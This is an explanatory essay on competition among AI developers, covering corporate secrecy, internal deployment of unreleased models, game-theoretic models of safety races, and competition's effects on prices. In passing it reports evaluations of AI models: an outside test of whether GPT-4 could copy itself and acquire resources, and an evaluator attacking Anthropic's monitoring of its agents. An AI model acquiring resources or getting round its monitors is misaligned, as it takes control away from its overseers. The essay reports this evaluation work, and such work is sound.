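# Competition between AI developers: secrecy, speed and whether the race serves beneficial goals

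## What AI developers keep secret and how that changed

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states believe that whoever reaches a capability first will take a large share of the reward. The extra reward for being first is called the first-mover advantage. A developer's lead is its distance, in time or capability, from its nearest rival. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest level of capability. They often cite the race to explain why they publish less than they used to, or why they release products sooner.

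AI development involves two races, one commercial and one geopolitical. In the commercial race, companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Sam Altman thought in these terms before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In the geopolitical race, the competitors are states, chiefly the United States and China. Jack Clark (2018), then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that good policy would let the US lead the development of AI and so coordinate the world's response to it. The two races call for different kinds of secrecy. A published paper helps domestic and foreign competitors alike, but a government worried about foreign states may be content for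 its own companies to learn from one another.

People hold roughly four views of this competition, and a person can hold more than one. Critics say the race makes developers secretive and careless, because each fears that a rival will profit from anything it shares and from any delay. Defenders say competition brings faster progress and a good deal of openness, because a company that trails can win users by giving its model away. Others, including some inside the leading companies, agree that the race is dangerous but conclude that a careful developer must stay at the front and guard its methods. A fourth group objects less to the race's speed than to its direction, saying it pulls effort away from the benefits, such as cures for disease, that its participants use to justify it.

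### Five things a developer can disclose

Disclosure means telling the public or an outside body how a developer built a model, what the model can do, how risky it is or how people use it. A company can disclose some kinds of information and withhold others, and who gains or loses depends on which kinds it discloses.

Academics, startups and rivals gain when a company publishes its methods, meaning the architecture of the network (how its computations fit together) and the recipe for training it. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, quotes Josh Albrecht of the startup Imbue, who thought the most successful AI companies were "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia". The company that paid for the research gives up part of its lead, but it gains scientific prestige and can more easily hire researchers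 who like to publish.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Releasing them, a practice known as open weights, frees users and researchers from depending on the developer, but the developer loses income from selling access and can never recall the model. It also helps people with bad intentions. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti also quotes, warned that skilled attackers could download such systems and disable their safety features.

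Disclosing training data and computing power lets outsiders see what went into a model. Writers and publishers can learn whether a company used their work, and scientists can check whether the training data included questions on which the model later scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that parts of BIG-bench, a standard collection of test problems, were accidentally included in the training data, so the company discarded its results on that test. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the same check. Figures on computing power are useful mostly to competitors and regulators, and publishing them can speed up the race. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards a company's own research could push its rivals to speed up theirs.

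Safety evidence consists of test results, incident records and analyses that bear on whether a model is dangerous. The public and governments have the most to gain from seeing it, but publishing it can embarrass the developer, and a detailed account of safeguards also helps anyone trying to get around them. Sharing the evidence privately with an independent evaluator largely avoids these problems and can even help the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses that the company could then fix.

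Finally, developers keep secret the existence of models they use but have not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A developer that stays silent can use its best model for its own research while rivals can neither study nor copy it, but everyone else loses the chance to prepare. Stix and colleagues found only thin evidence on the practice: OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out half a year later.

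### From shared recipes to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015. It said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015).

Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, was already describing the limits of that promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had challenged Musk with a blog post on whether AI should be open. The post considered a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap by an AI system to abilities far beyond human ones. In a reply of 2 January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever agreed that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as AI came closer to being built, "it will make sense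 to start being less open". He added that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange eight years later to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. The body of the post left out a parenthesis from Sutskever's sentence, which VentureBeat quotes in full. In it, he said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". So openness helped OpenAI compete for scientists from the start. The argument for ending it concerned dangerous AI in the wrong hands, not competition from rivals.

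Google, meanwhile, was publishing its research in what now looks like unusual detail. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models and the T in OpenAI's GPT. The paper disclosed almost everything, including the equations, the size of each layer, the training data (about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences for one of the two translation tasks), the hardware (one machine with eight Nvidia chips), the training time (three and a half days for the larger model), an estimate of the total computation and the settings of the training algorithm. A competent group elsewhere could repeat the work, and many did.

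In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The Charter also says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge itself, because safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. On publishing, the Charter follows the 2016 email. OpenAI was still releasing most of its research but expected to release less, citing safety and security.

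OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it created a mass market. Three months later Jeff Dean, the longtime head of AI at Google, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omission to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One graph in the report illustrates the new style by presenting a real scientific result without the underlying amount of computation. It shows how accurately OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from far smaller training runs, but its computation axis sets GPT-4 equal to 1, so readers cannot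 recover the actual figure.

OpenAI did disclose safety evidence. The report described risks and tests at length, including an early trial by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It could not, though the group had neither the final version nor permission to train the model further for the task. OpenAI also openly acknowledged the danger of racing. It feared that the launch might lower safety standards across the industry and speed up development, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work and refinement beforehand. It had asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce the danger. Their suggestions included a quieter launch and a further six-month delay, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

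Of the two stated grounds for secrecy, Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave more weight to competition. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports his main reason as "it is simply a competitive environment", and OpenAI hoped to keep rivals from copying its work quickly. Sutskever said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, quoted on downes.ca, he called both reasons "self evident" and again emphasized that many companies wanted to build the same thing. Asked there why OpenAI had changed course, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (reproduced in timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*). That is somewhat at odds with his 2016 email, which treated openness as a temporary policy that served its purpose.

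The question of secrecy has since moved from how companies build their models to which models they have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November 2026 and found that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they sell. One of them, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the company permanently, because many no longer think anyone can release them safely. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in response.

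The law only partly covers developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to describe how they use a model, including to build other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what information about internal use a company must disclose.

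### Reasons for secrecy other than the race

Anyone who blames the race for all this silence has to reckon with several other motives.

Misuse is the reason for secrecy that developers mention most readily, and it was the one Sutskever gave in 2016. Another is theft, and Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors among those who might break into a company and steal its weights or training methods. Developers can also copy a stronger model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that developers would hold back their largest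 models, partly for fear of distillation and partly because such models cost too much to serve, and would sell cheaper ones distilled from them.

Outsiders can only infer that copyright was also a motive for secrecy, since OpenAI cited only competition and safety in its report. The inference is reasonable because a company that lists the books and articles in its training data gives their owners evidence for a lawsuit. Kahn recounts that when GPT-4 appeared, Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that OpenAI was disclosing "nothing" about the contents of its training set.

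Pressure from investors is another reason for secrecy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarises a press report that DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, at a time when investors worried that its parent company had lost an early lead to OpenAI. A current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers today. This pressure is an indirect effect of competition, whereas fear of scrutiny would affect even a company with no rivals. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer that admits its models work for long stretches with little human oversight may attract the attention of regulators and the press.

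What a company withholds, and from whom, helps somewhat to tell these motives apart. Fear of lawsuits would explain hiding the training data but hardly the number of chips. A developer worried only about misuse could still show its methods confidentially to a regulator or an evaluator. Competition best explains why a company would withhold whatever would help a rival build the same product and publish the rest. Anthropic described its own practice this way to Albergotti, saying it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. The GPT-4 report follows much the same pattern. Sutskever's explanation also deserves more weight than most corporate statements, because he put competition first when he could have led with safety, which would have sounded nobler. But he was speaking about one model in 2023 and expected safety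 to become a more important reason later. It is a much stronger reason for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding now.

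## The case that racing makes developers secretive and careless

Critics of the race base their argument on incentives, so it can hold even if everyone running an AI company means well. They argue that whoever builds a powerful system first takes most of the reward, while testing and other precautions use time and computing power that could have gone into building it. If the system causes a disaster, the harm falls on everybody, so the company that took the risk suffers only part of it. A company that publishes its methods also helps its rivals catch up. Each developer therefore has reason to hide its methods and shorten its tests, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

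Economists call this kind of race a collective action problem, in which all the competitors would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by pressing on. When each one lowers its precautions because the others might, the result is a race to the bottom.

People make this argument about both companies and states. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to work out how to control very capable systems, draw resources away from that work, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

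### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal version of this argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It describes several teams competing to build the first true AI, assuming that such an AI would be extremely powerful.

In the model, each team's capability at building AI, c, is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise works as intended.

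A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to reductions by the others.

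Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution and wins, it gets 1 and the follower gets 0.5. But the follower can expect nearly 0.8 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8 and overtaking the leader. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the follower no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.4. To beat the leader then, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.2 and would expect slightly less than 0.2, whereas it expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. The race settles with the leader at 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. The leader now expects 0.4 instead of 1, and the follower 0.2 instead of 0.5.

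In this case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the same lead of 0.2 would mean an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely careful.

The paper also gives formulas for the overall chance of disaster, before anyone knows how large the lead will be, in three situations: no team knows any team's capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. The table gives their results with μ set at 2, so differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

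| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk everywhere in the table except for two teams that know nothing, whose risk stays at zero. With these numbers, adding teams also raises the risk. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk by making a weak, and therefore reckless, team less likely to win. The risk also rises as μ shrinks. If capability hardly matters and any team can win by being reckless enough, the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

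Surprisingly, the last three columns show that the race becomes more dangerous as teams know more. A team that knows nothing about its position has no particular reason to skimp on safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader skimps whenever another team is close behind, which happens much more often than all the teams being weak. The order of the last two columns can flip when enmity and μ are both low, but the race is always safest when teams know nothing.

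Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is much less realistic now. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance show that at least one developer knew a good deal about its own capability before the model was finished.

The model supports the charge that racing makes developers careless, but it complicates the case against secrecy, because within the model, hiding one's capability from rivals makes the race safer. According to a footnote in the paper, such secrecy can interfere with building the trust that teams would need for an agreement. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a later model, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. The 2013 model can't be used to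 argue for or against hiding methods, because it treats capability as fixed and teams in it cannot learn from one another.

### Why other industries do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not generally skip safety trials to get there. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, discuss this comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that in established industries, a company that causes harm usually bears the consequences. Customers avoid products they believe to be unsafe, courts award damages, and regulators keep untested products off the market, which together limit how much safety companies will sacrifice to compete.

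They expected customers, lawsuits and regulation to be weaker safeguards in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and the developer may not be able to either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would no longer deter developers from risking one. National regulation may push companies abroad. And if AI advances in sudden leaps, a developer could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

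None of this makes a race to the bottom inevitable, and Askell and colleagues set out a condition for avoiding it. Let p be a developer's confidence that its rival will be careful. Let a be its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless and d if both are careless. The developer should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Anything that raises p, a or b helps, and so does anything that lowers c or d. Liability and fines lower c and d, and inspections can raise p. In the paper's example, the American nuclear industry's self-regulating body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care. One likely reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

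They also concede more than critics of the race usually do. Being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A collective action problem among companies can also be good for everyone else, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. Competition over AI becomes a public problem only to the extent that it harms outsiders.

### A prize not worth winning

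*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the chance that it proves disastrous rises. Past a certain number of firms in the model, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the winner always expects to gain from winning.

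A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI would bring the winner 5, but has an even chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 10 and leaves no prize. On average, the winner loses 2.5. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI still faces the catastrophe, so it expects to lose 5. If it enters with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 3.75, so it enters. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said firms would still race "because other firms are racing." Bueno de Mesquita added that this may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would free each of them from the pressure to keep up.

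The paper complicates the case for one popular remedy, rationing computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses investment theory to reach a similar result, and describes a "suicide region" in which firms rush to deploy at an expected loss. Askell and colleagues are less optimistic about lawsuits, but this paper finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even where the risk is existential. Because nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, companies would have to pay beforehand, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

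### Releasing too early, and too late

These models are about building AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the narrower decision of when to release it, which is where shortened testing would show up. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release now, or spend a period testing and then release if the test finds nothing wrong. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market later on, because it has data from users and because switching to another product is inconvenient.

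Suppose the whole market is worth 1 per period and the two firms' models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. An unsafe release costs 5 in liability, testing catches every unsafe model, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. If both firms test, each expects to earn 0.4. If only one tests, the firm that releases at once expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and earn 0.64 in the second, for a total of 0.44, while the firm that tests expects 0.16. The second firm could raise that to 0.3 by also releasing at once. Both firms therefore skip testing and expect 0.3 each instead of 0.4, and the public faces a 20% risk of an unsafe release that testing would have prevented.

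Competition can also make firms too cautious. If tests are poor and the two firms' AI models are alike, the only good way to find out whether the models are safe is to release one, and each firm would rather the other did it. Both may then hold back even though releasing would increase their combined earnings. As the probability of danger rises in this theoretical model, the market moves from premature release to excessive caution, and finally to a point where no firm would release an untested AI model, with or without competition.

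Choi and colleagues also calculate what share of the harm a firm should pay for. If consumers gain three times what the firm earns from a safe model, the firm should pay for a quarter of the total harm, because it collects a quarter of the total benefit. That would be enough if there were only one firm, but when two compete, each still wants to release before the other. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation of releases may be justified.

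All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model after one period and that the damage then stops. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own servers but false for open weights, which nobody can recall, so it probably makes experimenting on the public look safer than it sometimes is.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Several models suggest that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only some of the time, though many people describe it as one and often conclude that agreements to slow down are hopeless.

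*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategy is most successful. Careless developers work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, developers are careless against their collective interest only when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range they take care out of self-interest, and below it they are better off if everyone takes the risk. The lower limit is so high because the calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses. Bystanders would be unlikely to accept a 30% chance of disaster in exchange for speed. When the prize is a long way off, steady income matters more than winning, and careful strategies spread.

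*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by someone who teaches philosophy, disputes that description of the race. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI is worth −W. If both build, each is equally likely to get there first. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both sides suffer a catastrophe worth D, a large negative number.

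If the other side builds, building is the better reply, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − q) × W + q × D, where q is the probability of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is the (negative) value of catastrophe. That total is negative once q exceeds W / (W + |D|), and then neither side wants to build unless it expects the other to. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partners. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes when q passes 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%.

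The essay is right about the structure, and the conclusion matters because a treaty in a stag hunt needs no punishments. Each side only has to be sure enough that the other is complying. Under Askell and colleagues' condition, with the essay's payoffs of W at 1 and D at −9 and with q at 20%, a side should pause if it is more than 44% confident that the other will. If losing the race is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 71%. The essay is correct that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does make cooperation a good deal harder to achieve.

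The hypothetical firms that raced for a prize with negative value were also in a stag hunt, since each would have stopped if it had been sure the other would. The essay therefore offers a more hopeful reading of a similar situation, and the two readings differ mainly on whether rivals can check on each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously. When they are tied, they pause if they are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle and race if they are far beyond it.

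The philosopher Toby Ord, in the unpublished paper *AI races*, is more sceptical still about the race to the bottom. He argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because all of them have better options. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on part of the problem, such as publishing safety research. If the two teams in the worked example from *Racing to the Precipice* tossed a coin and the winner built its AI with every precaution, each would expect 0.75, against the 0.4 and 0.2 they get by racing. But the loser of the toss could still do better by breaking the deal and cutting its safety. Ord's argument is persuasive if companies can make binding promises. OpenAI promised something similar in its Charter, to stop competing with a careful rival, but it would judge for itself when the conditions had been met.

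### The assumptions that carry the argument

Most of the result depends on the size of the reward for being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much by separating the contest for commercial leadership from the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research. Removing the contest alone closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% if the chance is 25%. These shares fall to 65% and 44% when Gan averages over the order in which the two factors are removed. The numbers are illustrative, since Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed speed, but they suggest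 that the prize matters at least about as much as the shared danger.

Nobody knows how large that prize is. The research organisation RAND describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead wears away, as has happened with earlier technologies. In the second, AGI is different and the leader could stay ahead permanently. If the first view is right, developers have much less reason to cut corners, but they may still do so if they believe the second. Developers' beliefs about their position in the race also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), trailing players chose the unsafe option more readily.

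The argument also assumes that precautions slow a developer down. Some do, such as a month of testing before release. Others make the product more reliable and therefore easier to sell, so a developer has no competitive reason to drop them. Models of the race treat safety purely as a disadvantage, which is more accurate for dangers that customers cannot see than for those they can.

The claim about secrecy rests on less formal work than the claim about carelessness. Askell and colleagues note that a company can keep a first-mover advantage if it can patent its innovations or keep them secret, so each developer has a motive to stop publishing. Gan argues that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A lab that published alone would mostly give away its lead, and Gan concedes that real publication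 is late and partial and also reaches foreign rivals. Gan's argument is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn who is ahead, which doesn't help them catch up, whereas Gan's labs share the discoveries that would have put one of them ahead.

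## The case that competition brings progress and openness

Defenders of competition see speed as its main benefit, whereas in the models of carelessness it is mostly a drawback, because faster development brings the danger closer. Rival developers have to win users with better, cheaper or sometimes free products, while a monopolist could take its time and share nothing. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether rivals innovate more than monopolists.

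### Arrow, Schumpeter and the inverted U

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that an invention is worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, because part of what the monopolist earns from it only replaces profit the monopolist was already making.

Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns 400. An invention then cuts the cost to 10. The monopolist's best price is now 55, which sells 45 units and earns 2,025. It gains only 1,625, because it was already earning 400. In a competitive industry, where the price was 60 and nobody made a profit, the inventor can collect the whole 2,025 in royalties. The difference is proportionally larger for small improvements. If the invention cuts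 the cost only to 50, the monopolist gains 225, while the inventor collects 10 on each of the 40 units the competitive industry sells, for a total of 400.

Arrow assumes that nobody can enter the monopolist's market and that inventors can charge for their inventions. He concedes that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the gains from an invention, and he considers this the only reason to expect monopolies to invent more than competitive firms. *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), by Joseph Schumpeter, had emphasized that reason. Schumpeter argued that large firms with some protection from rivals have the money for research, and that the hope of monopoly profits makes the research worth paying for, which it rarely is if imitators can compete those profits away at once.

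Another exception to Arrow's result can arise when the innovation is a new product rather than a cheaper way to make an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can then have a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm facing competition, because it can set the prices of the old and new products together. This may matter in AI, where developers sell ranges of models.

The history of chatbots gives some support to both Schumpeter and Arrow. Google's profits from search paid for the research behind the transformer, as Schumpeter would have expected. But Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and didn't release it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users within four months. This closely fits Arrow's argument, since a company that earns its money from search has little to gain from a product that might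 replace search. Google also worried about false and offensive answers, so a critic of the race could say that competition pushed it to abandon caution.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence that Arrow and Schumpeter are each right about some levels of competition. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were as a share of sales. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. Innovation peaked near the middle of the sample, where profits were about 5% of sales.

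Innovation can itself change the level of competition, for instance when an inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore also tested the curve using changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found that it kept its shape.

They explain it with a model of two firms that are either tied or one step apart. Tied firms do research to escape competition, and they do more of it when a tie earns less. A trailing firm can only hope to draw level, so it has less reason to do research when ties earn little. It can also catch up by copying, without any research. The table shows an example in which the leader earns 0.5 per period and copying alone closes the gap at a rate of 0.25 per period. The other figures are also rates per period, and the last column includes catching up by copying.

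| Competition between tied firms | Research rate of each tied firm | Research rate of a trailing firm | Industry's overall rate of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (they collude and each earns 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.785 |
| Moderate (each earns about 0.17) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.793 |
| Fiercest (each earns nothing) | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.772 |

Fierce competition makes tied firms innovate so quickly that they don't stay tied for long. In the example, one firm is ahead 61% of the time when competition is lowest and 75% of the time when it is fiercest. The industry therefore spends more time with one firm ahead, which is when competition discourages research.

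Two features of AI suggest that it should benefit from fiercer competition than most industries do. The leading developers are close together, and in the British data, industries whose firms were technologically close patented more at every level of competition. Followers in AI also copy quickly, and in the model, easier copying raises the level of competition at which innovation peaks. But the model fits AI badly in one respect. Its leader never does research, because the follower would automatically copy the leader's previous technology and stay one step behind. AI developers are also hard to place on the British curve. Several of them lose money because they invest so heavily, and a measure based on profit would count that as extreme competition even if they faced few rivals.

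### Cheaper models and close followers

Executives often credit rivalry for the pace of AI. In June 2026, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between laboratories and said competitive pressure had helped drive progress (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Box builds on other companies' models, so Levie sees the competition closely, but he also gains when those companies undercut one another. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so soon without the rivalry between those two companies. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without competition.

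The clearest benefit to users is lower prices. The research group Epoch AI calculated how quickly the price of matching a fixed score fell on six standard tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. Across all the tests and scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were too recent to know whether they would last.

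Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrive at a lower figure, which is probably a better guide because they counted the full cost of running a test. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which uses more tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for). From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. At that rate, a task that cost $100 at the start of a year would cost $10 to $20 at the end.

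Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of competition from that of better technology. Any company with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. If closed models become cheaper faster than open ones, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. The researchers found signs of this, including a sudden price drop among mid-range closed models that didn't occur among open ones. But better algorithms accounted for more of the overall decline, about threefold a year, than either cheaper hardware or thinner margins.

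This is weaker support for competition than the headline figures suggest. But developers may have looked for better algorithms because their rivals were doing so. That is one of competition's main effects, and a comparison of margins cannot detect it.

For users who always want the best model, however, costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On one science test, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that such costs can be significant at first but doubts that they last, because the price of any given capability falls so quickly. Competition has therefore most benefited users who can wait for prices to fall.

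Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the price of a token fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved about every 13 months for the cheapest class of models and every 19 months for the middle class. These rates are slower than the other rates partly because Du tracks the price per token, and a token from a cheap model in 2026 buys much better work than one from 2020.

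Many developers are also competing. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China 35, and companies made over 90% of notable models worldwide. The number of developers near the frontier is smaller than these figures suggest, because one company can release several models and a notable model may not be among the best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by a handful of other American and Chinese companies.

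Other developers are not far behind the leaders. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which reportedly performed as well in tests as Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Dean Ball had recently joined OpenAI as its head of "strategic futures", so he had little reason to flatter a competitor's model. He rated Kimi K3 a little lower, but thought it matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026 on long programming tasks, which implies a lag of about four to six months. He also doubted that distillation could explain its performance.

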